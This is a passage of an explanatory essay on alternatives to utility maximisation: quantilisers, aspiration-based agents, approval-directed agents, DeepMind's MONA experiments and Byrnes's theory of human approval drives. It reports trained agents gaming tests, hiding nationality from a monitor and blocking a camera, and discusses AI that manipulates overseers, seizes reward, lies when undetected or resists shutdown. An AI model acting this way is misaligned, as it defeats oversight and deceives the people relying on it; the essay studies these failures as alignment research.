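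The quantilisers learned to copy the human attempts that scored best on the proxy. They achieved a better true score than the maximiser on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with q at 1% did substantially better on the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. The experiments were small, with only a few hundred or a few thousand human attempts to learn from, and the agents could only approximate a true quantiliser.

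The results also didn't follow the theory closely. Taylor's guarantee covered only the pinball task, yet quantilising helped most with hopping. The guarantee requires an upper limit on an action's unmeasured value, which is the value the proxy leaves out. To see why, suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1,000. The average unmeasured value of ordinary behaviour is then zero. But if the harmful actions score slightly higher on the proxy, a quantiliser with q at 50% will choose only those, and its average unmeasured value will be −1,000. The guarantee can still be applied to the harms alone, but ordinary behaviour already does an average harm of 500, and the guarantee would allow twice that.

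Carey proves that without any upper or lower limit on unmeasured value, only pure imitation has a guarantee. This matters for an agent concerned with the whole future, because almost anything it does could have enormous unmeasured effects, good or bad.

### The temptation to lower q

A quantiliser is also less useful than a maximiser whose goal is right. Suppose a cancer researcher would think of a particular cure one time in a billion. With q at 1%, a quantiliser would choose this cure at most one time in 10 million. To choose it reliably, the agent would need q to be about one in a billion. The guarantee would then allow a catastrophe that people cause one time in a million to become certain. Quantilising can produce extraordinary results safely only if catastrophic plans are far rarer than useful ones. Taylor suggests a version that keeps the agent's impact low only in a restricted domain,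 which might preserve more of the benefits elsewhere.

*Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilisers, describes q as a setting users can adjust to suit their risk tolerance. But a company that lowered q from 1% to 0.1% would probably get better results straight away, while a tenfold increase in a small risk might go unnoticed for years. Its competitors would then have a reason to lower q too.

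In principle, a quantiliser offers the same protection whether its goal is paperclips or welfare. People almost never try to turn everyone into hedonium, so the agent would rarely try it either. But a total utilitarian has a much stronger motive to lower q than a paperclip manufacturer does. If the agent's measure of welfare is right, a plan that people would hardly ever consider might produce fifty times as much welfare as an ordinary one, and raising q makes the agent less likely to choose it.

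### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues want to give agents goals that involve no quantity to maximise. The user chooses one or more things to measure and sets the range they should fall in, called an aspiration. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each.

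Unlike a satisficer's threshold, a range can have an upper end. A machine that makes a trillion paperclips has failed if the user asked for about a million. The user can also set a range for the chance of success, such as 95% to 99%. Endless checking would then push the chance above the range, which removes the incentive to keep checking that Bostrom described.

*Aspiration-based designs 2* explains the basic algorithm with a robot butler that shops for apples. Suppose the household wants an average of 2.5 apples per trip. The butler aims for exactly that average, because any differences will even out over many weeks. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

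The butler first works out the smallest and largest average it could achieve after each action. It then sets each action's aim to the achievable average closest to 2.5.

| Action | Smallest average | Largest average | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, it picks one action whose aim is no higher than 2.5 and another whose aim is no lower. It can use any rule to choose them. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks with a probability of 5/6 and then buys three apples, for an average of 2.5 apples.

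If the butler picks staying at home and the bus, it always takes the bus, because the bus can achieve an average of exactly 2.5 apples. That is a quarter of the way from the bus's lowest possible average, 2, to its highest, 4. When the butler reaches the market, it therefore aims for a quarter of the way from three apples to six, which is 3.75. It buys three apples with a probability of 3/4 and six with a probability of 1/4. Since it reaches the market two-thirds of the time, the average is again 2.5.

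The butler calculates the largest possible number of apples only so that it knows what it can achieve. According to the theorem behind the algorithm, the average will always match the target if the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable. The version by Dima and colleagues extends this to several measurements at once.

But an average can be on target even when the possible outcomes are terrible. An agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could toss a weighted coin to decide whether to cause an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, and the average temperature would be exactly right. The algorithm therefore uses its freedom of choice to look for moderate actions. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble human behaviour, or that don't put the agent in a position to throw the world into disorder. They recommend treating these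 as loose preferences and keeping some randomness, because an agent that minimised a measure of danger would exploit the gaps in that measure too.

Good rules for moderation have proved hard to find, even in toy problems. In one, the agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could pick at most six a day. Heitzig's group tried two simple rules for avoiding extremes. One led the agent to pick six apples on each of the first two days, and the other to pick none for the first four days and six on each of the last two.

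Dima and colleagues ran numerical experiments to test how much computation their method needs. On random decision trees, the number of rounds needed to prepare the agent seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of things measured. The experiments did not test whether a powerful agent of this kind would be safe.

An aspiration-based agent is a maximiser only in the trivial sense that Shah's twitching robot is one, though some critics call it a maximiser under another name. A more serious objection is that a competent agent with the wrong goal is dangerous even if it doesn't maximise. It could make a million paperclips by a method that kills people, or build a maximiser to hit its target precisely. Dima and colleagues argue that an action chosen at random from many adequate ones is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is plausible for easy tasks, but most plans that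 achieve a very ambitious target might be harmful.

Suppose the designers of the utilitarian machine ask for a total welfare between 10,000 and 12,000 units. The machine could leave people about four-fifths of the resources and turn the rest into hedonium. It could also kill everyone, turn a little over a fifth of the resources into hedonium and leave the rest unused. To rule out the killing, the designers could require that at least eight billion people survive, and add further conditions for freedom, health and whatever else they want to protect. No amount of hedonium could outweigh these conditions, but anything the designers forgot would have no protection. A total utilitarian would also still consider at least 38,000 units of potential welfare wasted.

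## What changes if the agent picks the actions a person would approve of?

The designers of an aspiration-based agent still have to describe the outcomes they want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2014 that an agent could instead score each action by how highly a particular person would rate it. This agent still takes the action with the highest score, but most people would disapprove of turning the Earth into paperclips or hedonium, so those actions would score low.

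### Arthur and Hugh

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes an AI, Arthur, and its human overseer, Hugh. For every action it could take, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate that action if he thought about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh doesn't have to rate them himself and could oversee many such agents while doing something else. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had advantages he lacks in reality, such as powerful computers, a staff of assistants, or hours to consider a choice that Arthur makes in a second.

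Christiano later grouped this design with similar ones under the name "act-based agents". In another Arbital essay, he applies the name to agents that imitate what their user would do and to agents that learn what their user would like them to do next. All of these agents act on what the user wants done now rather than on how the user wants the world to end up.

A comment called *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains the idea with the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move its network suggests before searching. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a long search. Arthur likewise looks for what Hugh would want done next if Hugh had thought hard about it.

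### Rating actions instead of outcomes

A goal-directed agent chooses the action with the highest expected U(outcome), where U is its utility function. An approval-directed agent chooses the action with the highest expected V(action), where V is the rating Hugh would give the action on reflection. The table uses invented figures to show how each agent would score three actions for a paperclip firm.

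| Action | Expected paperclips (U) | Hugh's expected rating (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Order more wire | 10 million | 0.6 |
| Redesign a machine | 15 million | 0.9 |
| Seize a steel plant | 900 million | 0 |

The paperclip maximiser seizes the plant, while Arthur redesigns the machine. Hugh wants paperclips too, so he prefers the redesign to the wire. But he would reject the theft however many paperclips it produced, even if he had never thought about steel plants before. To rule out the theft using U, the designers would have had to write into it property, the law and everything else that the seizure would damage.

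Arthur is still a maximiser. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's page of collected doubts, includes the complaint that such an agent is "still taking the action that argmaxes some score", meaning the action that scores highest. But Arthur's score gives it less reason to seek power than a paperclip count would. Every extra tonne of steel allows more paperclips, but owning more steel doesn't improve Hugh's opinion of an action he dislikes. Arthur also considers only the rating of its next action, so it gains nothing by arranging the world to make its later actions score well.

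Arthur's behaviour depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it thinks Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur takes the risk.

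Christiano suggests that Hugh should penalise a disastrous crossing heavily and excessive caution only slightly. For instance, Hugh could always rate turning back 0.999, and rate crossing 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it fails. Arthur would then turn back. These ratings are close to utilities, so Hugh has to weigh outcomes even though Arthur's designers do not have to.

### What the designers no longer have to settle

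In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that to define U, the designers would have to say how good entire futures are, including worlds as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. He thinks nobody could judge these without knowing more than humanity does now and resolving every open question about values. Rating an action is much easier, because Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh can guide Arthur by working out which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence, without finding out where it is.

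The designers also don't have to choose a theory of tiny probabilities or infinite value. If Pascal's mugger asked for Hugh's wallet, Arthur would only have to predict whether Hugh would approve of handing it over, and Hugh probably wouldn't. Most people wouldn't approve of the 51% bet that doubles or destroys everything either. This protection depends on Hugh's good sense, since an overseer who accepted Wilkinson's case for Fanaticism might approve of some bets that are very unlikely to pay off.

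Unlike a paperclip maximiser, Arthur has no built-in motive to protect its goal. It judges a change to its own design like any other action, by estimating how Hugh would rate it. Arthur makes a repair if Hugh would approve of it, and shuts down if Hugh would rate that above carrying on.

Choosing actions a person would approve of may avoid the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine resists shutdown so that it can find out what people want and then act alone. Christiano considers an extreme case suggested by Yudkowsky, in which the machine takes apart its user's brain to learn everything it contains. An approval-directed agent wouldn't do this, because even a poor judge of people could predict that the user would object.

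Christiano also expects design mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh were bored and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly too, and people would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal for the whole world would have a reason to hide the error. In his essay on act-based agents, Christiano compares the right interpretation of human wishes to the centre of a huge crater. An agent with a wrong interpretation anywhere in the crater would still conclude that it should ask the user what to do and not manipulate them, and this would eventually lead it to the right interpretation. He does not prove that the crater is as wide as he thinks.

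### Improving the overseer along with the agent

Arthur acts only on plans that look good both to itself and to Hugh, so the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever of them is less capable. If Hugh is a weak chess player, Arthur may have to make the moves Hugh thinks are good instead of moves that are actually good.

One remedy is for Hugh to rate smaller steps, such as Arthur's decisions about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final moves. Arthur might make billions of these decisions. If Hugh would approve of each one after careful thought, the decisions together could produce much better chess than he could play.

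Christiano's larger plan is to start with simple agents and ordinary overseers, then improve both together. Arthur could advise Hugh on his ratings, help him design a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano thinks a person could take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds. He expects the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is today. The plan works only if each overseer can recognise a better one and approves of moving to it.

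Arthur might also develop goals of its own while trying to predict Hugh. For example, it might run a calculation to make its prediction more accurate. Christiano suggests that Hugh's approval should govern these internal steps too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would approve of it. A search for actions that Hugh would overrate could then get a low rating before it found any such actions.

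This rule can't cover every operation the computer performs, because working out what Hugh thinks takes many tiny operations. At the lowest level, the computer has to follow its program without consulting anyone. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent of this kind without giving it internal goals.

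### Would Arthur predict Hugh correctly?

In a comment on his own essay, Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that an agent that studies people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility. It would then fill in the details with its own slightly wrong ideas about human values, probability and decision-making. If killing its users came out best by that standard, the agent would predict that they approved of it. Predicted approval would be equivalent to a utility function, and the agent would be as dangerous as any other maximiser.

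Christiano replies that this would be an obviously bad prediction, because people don't generally endorse actions that leave them dead. He thinks a machine could learn this quite easily. He accepts that the error might look obvious only because humans are good at predicting other humans, so the disagreement is about how hard it would be for a machine to notice the error.

Ryan Carey, who ran the experiments with quantilisers, added a different objection. An agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted rating may find a rare one about which its predictions are badly wrong. If it samples from the actions people ordinarily take, it will probably choose something acceptable, even if it misunderstands people a little.

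Suppose one action in 100,000 is terrible but has a higher predicted rating than every good action. If Arthur compares 100 actions, the chance that they include such an error is about 0.1%. If it compares a million, the chance is more than 99.99%. Christiano's crater makes large errors less likely, but a wide enough search can still find one. Quantilising over Hugh's ordinary actions would reduce this risk but also make Arthur less useful.

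### Consequences that Hugh can't foresee

Some critics of this approach object that the paperclip maximiser's plan is bad because it kills everyone, and that it would be just as bad if somebody had approved it.

In Christiano's proposal, Hugh should give an action a higher rating if he expects it to have better consequences than another. The agent has to rely on his view of those consequences, including any he considers too terrible to accept in exchange for paperclips.

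If Hugh can't understand a good plan, it gets a low rating and Arthur abandons it, which wastes some of Arthur's intelligence but hurts nobody directly. Bad plans that look good are harder to handle. Suppose Arthur proposes a new paperclip coating whose production waste will poison the town's water in twenty years. If neither of them can foresee this, rating actions is no safer than rating outcomes. If Arthur knows about the poison and Hugh doesn't, Hugh may approve of the coating. Christiano therefore wants the overseer to consider everything the agent knows when reflecting on an action. He calls it a big open question whether a person could become well enough informed by working with AI assistants for, say, a week.

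### Rating a plan before or after it happens

Hugh's ratings also depend on when he gives them. The table adds some dishonest plans to the firm's options, again with invented figures.

| Plan | Hugh's rating today | Hugh's rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the machine well | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Redesign it badly and hide the faults | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Brainwash Hugh into loving every plan | 0 | 1 |

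Suppose a person asks an agent to redesign a machine. An agent that tries to get the best rating from him afterwards will brainwash him, whereas one that goes by his opinion today will redesign the machine well. Steven Byrnes makes this distinction in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) and credits it to a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. Relying on the person's current opinion resembles an older way to stop an agent from tampering with its own utility function, which is to have the agent use its current function to judge any plan to change that function.

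Approval can therefore be dangerous if it is an outcome the agent tries to bring about. Byrnes's later post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers asking a ruthless AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If the AI only wanted people to be pleased with its answer in the short term, it would try to convince them whether or not the plan was sound. If it wanted them to be pleased in the long term, it would have a reason to take over the world and brainwash them.

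In practice, ratings that come after the action are hard to avoid. Designers might teach Arthur what Hugh approves of by having Hugh enter ratings for some of Arthur's past actions. A clever Arthur would learn that "approval" means whatever rating Hugh enters later. Christiano thinks Arthur would only predict these ratings and not try to manipulate them, but he admits that they depend partly on what Arthur does. He calls the method promising but wouldn't want to use it when the stakes are high.

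Rating plans in advance doesn't entirely prevent manipulation either. If Hugh or a stand-in has to look at a plan to rate it, the agent may find plans that distort his judgement just by being seen. Christiano acknowledges that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

### When the overseer is a utilitarian

Approval protects people from hedonium only if the overseer disapproves of hedonium. The table shows how two overseers rate the ways the earlier machine could divide 1,000 units of resources between people and hedonium. The ordinary overseer's ratings are invented, while the maximising utilitarian's are the total welfare divided by 50,000.

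| Plan | Total welfare | Ordinary overseer | Maximising utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people everything | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Leave people 1% and turn the rest into hedonium | 49,510 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Kill everyone and turn everything into hedonium | 50,000 | 0 | 1 |

If the utilitarian is the overseer, Arthur kills everyone to raise its rating by 0.01. This is the original problem again, except that the maximising now comes from the overseer's moral theory.

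Few real utilitarians would give these ratings. Many of them follow moral rules and distrust any calculation that justifies murder. A machine that maximises total welfare would apply their theory without those rules or that distrust, whereas Arthur goes by what they would actually say about the plan and won't carry it out if they would recoil from it. In this respect, approval is safer than a utility function, even one that comes from the same person.

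But longer reflection might remove the doubts. Christiano warns that someone who thought for a very long time could reach surprising conclusions, such as caring less about the real world or believing they live in a simulation. He prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

A convinced utilitarian could also make the result permanent. Arthur gets its attitude to changing its own design from Hugh, so it stays open to correction only if he wants it to. He might approve of Arthur turning itself into an ordinary welfare maximiser, so that he couldn't stop it if he later changed his mind. Everyone else would have no say unless the designers included them among the overseers.

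### Google DeepMind's test of the idea

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned approval of actions into a training method. They credit Christiano with a similar idea. The method changes reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent by trial and error to earn rewards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over a whole task, so a step can earn credit for rewards that it makes possible later. MONA trains each step only on

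immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training itself is short-sighted, and any foresight has to come from the overseer. An agent can still learn a long plan, provided that each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

The researchers wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They used three tasks. In each comparison on the two language-model tasks, they gave both methods the same feedback.

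| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem | More varied tests and better code |
| Summarise a loan application without revealing nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that conveyed nationality through their tone | Neutral summaries and decisions that ignored nationality |
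| Push a box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

For the first two tasks, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the programming task, it earned a reward for writing correct tests and then for writing code that passed them. One problem was to write a program that sorts a list. After ordinary training, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned any list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across the task, MONA agents earned less of the training reward but did better on tests they hadn't written.

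The loan task used invented applications in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

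The camera task took place on a four-by-four grid. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but the task ended as soon as the camera saw a box go in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures for neural networks from data that Google DeepMind released. Agents trained the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA made it stop.

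### What counts as approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on results. In the loan task, they based the approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this led the copy to make decisions that earned more reward. Training was still short-sighted, but the approval now rewarded summaries for the decisions they led to. Letting Hugh rate a plan after he has seen how it turned out carries much the same danger.

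Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next. A stricter overseer could approve only of steps they would know how to follow up themselves, which is safer but rules out more good plans. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet that the agent would earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it worked.

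MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, for instance, an agent could look at the expected answers and write code that prints them. It could also mislead the overseer about its current step. Designers have to choose steps small enough for a person to judge, and it is uncertain how small those steps would need to be for a superhuman agent.

The method also gives up useful foresight. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it.

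The MONA paper proves that MONA need not be limited to copying people. If an expert's approval accurately reflects the reward expected if the expert took over after each step, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. MONA was developed for future agents whose mistakes people might be unable to detect or reverse, and the paper does not recommend it for the systems of its time.

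### Replacing the ideal overseer

In the camera task, the approval came from a computer's calculation of the ideal behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced this calculation with two simple models trained on examples. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other whether it would lead to cheating. The difference between their predictions served as the approval.

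The best of these agents never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. The short training, the weaker approval or both may explain the poor result. The absence of cheating is only weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat.

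Byrnes sees the same two difficulties in any attempt to build Arthur. The agent would need a learned substitute for Hugh, because people consider several plans a second in ordinary life and a powerful AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations. Nobody knows what would happen when the substitute's judgements differed from his. The substitute would also be limited by Hugh's knowledge. For example, an AI inventing nanotechnology might consider a plan involving "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a phrase Byrnes made up) that Hugh wouldn't understand.

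Christiano's answer to both was Iterated Distillation and Amplification (the "IDA" in the title of Byrnes's post), a family of methods meant to train an agent to imitate an overseer who has AI assistance, then use that agent to assist the next overseer. Byrnes doesn't think any of these methods would work very well, but he wants to keep their idea of approval.

Byrnes's evidence that the idea could work in a highly capable mind comes from human pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, but imagining what Hugh would think of the trick puts him off. Alex judges the plan by Hugh's imagined reaction before acting on it, as Arthur is supposed to do with Hugh's predicted reaction. Byrnes attributes this to a human drive for approval, and concedes that other motives might still lead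 Alex to go ahead.

Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this can lead to a safe design. One commenter said that if the approval an agent imagines drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects the drift. Byrnes replied that he wasn't offering a plan, and that he studies people for ideas, as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds without building a plane that looked like one. Christiano's original proposal includes a partial safeguard against drift. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person even if Arthur has predicted his answer correctly, so that Arthur will also ask when its prediction is wrong.

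## Could an agent want approval in the way people do?

Alex's pride in his honesty is one example from Steven Byrnes's larger theory of why most people are neither paperclip maximisers nor ruthless utilitarians. Byrnes expects future AI to be ruthless unless someone designs it otherwise. Most people are an awkward exception, because they are intelligent and can plan years ahead but aren't ruthless. He thinks this is because the human brain makes it rewarding to be well regarded, and even to imagine being well regarded. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he rejects the common explanation that humans just aren't clever or reflective enough to be ruthless.

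### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with an inborn reward function, which makes eating feel good to a hungry person and makes pain feel bad. A reward here is a signal inside the brain that eating cheese may cause, not the cheese itself. People learn desires because whatever they were thinking about just before a reward comes to seem good in itself.

*Social drives 1* (2025) attributes much of social life to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The circuit's effect depends on whether you see another person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you.

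| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure pleases you and their suffering hurts you | Approval Reward: their good opinion pleases you and their bad opinion hurts you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering pleases you | Provocation Reward: picking a fight pleases you |

Byrnes worked out what such a circuit might look like from general principles about brains and learning, and the groups of neurons in it are still a hypothesis. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises his wider picture of the brain, in which a mostly hardwired part steers a part that learns, but that praise doesn't test the hypothesis. His claims about behaviour could still be right if the circuit turned out to be wrong, because we can observe that people like to be liked without studying their brains.

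### Why sympathy alone would be dangerous

Sympathy makes people want to relieve suffering, and Byrnes thinks this is a large part of why moral principles against suffering appeal to them. But sympathy responds to how other people seem to feel, regardless of what they want. It therefore gives people some motive to put an unhappy friend into an experience machine against the friend's wishes, slip a magical antidepressant into the friend's drink, or interrupt a struggle that the friend finds meaningful. Hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, leads to the same conclusions.

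Most people don't want to do any of this, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward. Suppose your friend Zoe is miserable because her novel is going badly. The figures are invented.

| What you could do | Sympathy | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her company | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Secretly drug her | 8 | −10 | −2 |
| Stop thinking about her | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Sympathy alone favours the drug. Zoe will never find out, so she won't feel betrayed. The objection to the drug comes from imagining what people you admire would think of you. But if sympathy were more than twice as strong as it is, the drug would have the highest total.

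The last row describes a less dramatic failure. Someone else's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so sympathy also rewards looking away, or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He again explains this partly by approval, because people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

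In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes applies this to machines. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward, a motive copied from human kindness, would still be a maximising altruist. It might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or kill them and fill the universe with hedonium.

### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Programmers can't produce human-like pride just by rewarding good behaviour. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice their robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, but it could still break them in private. If the robot could see the button, it would want the button pressed and might eventually seize it.

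*Reward Function Design* (2025) calls such a reward "behaviorist", because it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. A behaviour-based reward can't distinguish between punishing lies and punishing lies that someone detects. Suppose a successful lie gains the robot 2 points and a detected one costs it 5. If p is the chance of detection, the average reward for lying is

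2(1 − p) − 5p = 2 − 7p

so lying pays whenever p is below about 29%. Better monitoring would make the robot lie less often, but it would also give the robot more reason to learn where the monitors are.

A thought-based reward depends on what the agent is thinking or planning. If the robot lost 3 points for merely considering a lie, lying would average −1 − 7p, which is negative even if detection is impossible. But a large enough gain would outweigh this penalty. If an undetected lie gained 10 points, the robot would still come out 7 points ahead.

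Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a brain could reward thoughts. Evolution could equip the brain to recognise a large spider in plain view, but not to recognise directly the belief that one is hiding nearby. If people felt bad only when they saw a spider, they could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that part of the brain learns which thoughts accompany a visible spider, then produces the same bad feeling when similar thoughts occur without one.

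Something similar would explain why people care about friends who are far away. According to Byrnes, the brain learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch. It keeps using what it has learned when nobody is there, but doesn't revise it then, so people don't gradually learn that harming an absent friend is painless. He imagines a supernatural being who offers his wife a small bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even if nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering hurts at once. An AI with a behaviour-based reward would not feel that pain.

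Imagined approval works the same way. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when wearing them alone, because they faintly sense how those friends would react. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if people turned their attention to such thoughts 10,000 times a day. He also uses approval to explain why people save up for a car. Saving feels good immediately because they are proud of the plan and may be telling their friends about it.

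One reader of Byrnes's post objected that a concept broad enough to cover saving for a car can explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that rival accounts don't. The objection is fair for the car example, but Byrnes's better evidence is that the drive seems to be missing in some people. He estimates that about 1% of people are sociopaths or close to it, and they can be highly capable while caring what others think of them only as a means to an end.

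*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a rival account. It proposes that people constantly simulate one another, and that doing what someone else would like, even a stranger, often feels good in itself. If so, an AI that became good at simulating people might be close to being kind. Byrnes points out that people also use their understanding of others against them. Jailers lock prison doors because they know that prisoners want to leave, and torturers rely on knowing what their victims feel. Since people can understand others without being kind to them, it is risky to expect an AI to acquire both traits together.

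### How wanting something can come to seem good

People often want things they wish they didn't want, such as sweets, and wish they enjoyed things they dislike, such as homework. A paperclip maximiser has no such conflict. Byrnes explains the difference by considering the effects of having a desire separately from how good the desired thing is.

Wanting something usually makes you more likely to get it. This is why a paperclip maximiser protects its goal, and it means that the machine wants to want paperclips simply because it wants paperclips.

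A desire can also have effects because other people detect it, as the driver does in the story of Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent surrounded by good enough mind-readers would have a reason to want whatever they rewarded it for wanting. Byrnes mentions this possibility but sets it aside because it has its own problems.

The remaining possibility is that the agent's own reward function responds directly to its thoughts. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward works mainly this way. If your friends admire people who enjoy long walks, it feels good to notice that you want to go for one and bad to notice that you want to stay in bed, even if you do stay in bed. Over time, you come to see the first desire as part of who you are and the second as a lapse.

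An agent of this kind has less reason to protect its current goals. If the people it admires think well of those who change their minds, changing its mind can seem good too. It would also find it natural to stop helping people in a way they disliked. Christiano hoped to build this attitude into an agent by having it predict a person's ratings. But Byrnes adds that Approval Reward also makes people want to impress someone in the future, which gives them the usual reasons to plan, deceive and resist change.

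### Does approval fit a utility function?

Byrnes claims that, under common assumptions, models of utility maximisers cannot include Approval Reward, at least in a form that would have the effects it has in people. The problem could be in the mathematics or in what people usually count as an outcome.

Suppose Alex has made a mistake at work and is deciding whether to tell Hugh. The figures are again invented.

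| Alex's plan | Hugh's opinion of him afterwards | Alex's pride in the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the mistake | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Hide the mistake | 8 | −5 | 3 |

Alex should hide the mistake if the outcome includes only how things stand afterwards, but admit it if the outcome also includes what he thinks and feels on the way there. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows a utility function over either kind of outcome, so Alex's pride can count towards his utility.

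Byrnes draws the same distinction in *Reward Function Design*, using an example of Yudkowsky's. A restaurant customer, like the candidate who kept bribing the dean, keeps paying to swap one pizza for another. The money is wasted if the customer cares only about which pizza they eat, but they may be paying for the pleasure of making the waiter run back and forth. Byrnes also describes a machine that scores each plan partly by how many paperclips will result and partly by how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. No ranking of the distant future captures that idea, because a machine could take control today and hand it back later.

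If the list of outcomes is widened to include the agent's own thoughts and actions, every behaviour fits some utility function, as Shah's example of a twitching robot shows. Such a function would describe a proud agent without explaining how to build one.

It could also describe the wrong agent. A machine designed to maximise the total pride it would ever feel would have reason to acquire more computers, extend its life, and change its own mind so that everything made it proud. This is the hedonium story with pride in place of pleasure. Human pride is mostly about what a person is doing now, and its standards change with the company they keep. A closer model would therefore score each plan by the agent's present reaction to it, with no running total to increase. This differs greatly from the usual picture, in which one fixed function ranks states of the outside world. Byrnes's claim is right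 about that picture but would be wrong about utility functions in general.

### Building the drive into a machine

Nobody knows how to program Approval Reward, as Byrnes acknowledges. His *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls for more research on which rewards would produce a less ruthless agent. Nearly all the reward functions researchers now use are behaviour-based. The details of the human version are uncertain, and an AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people.

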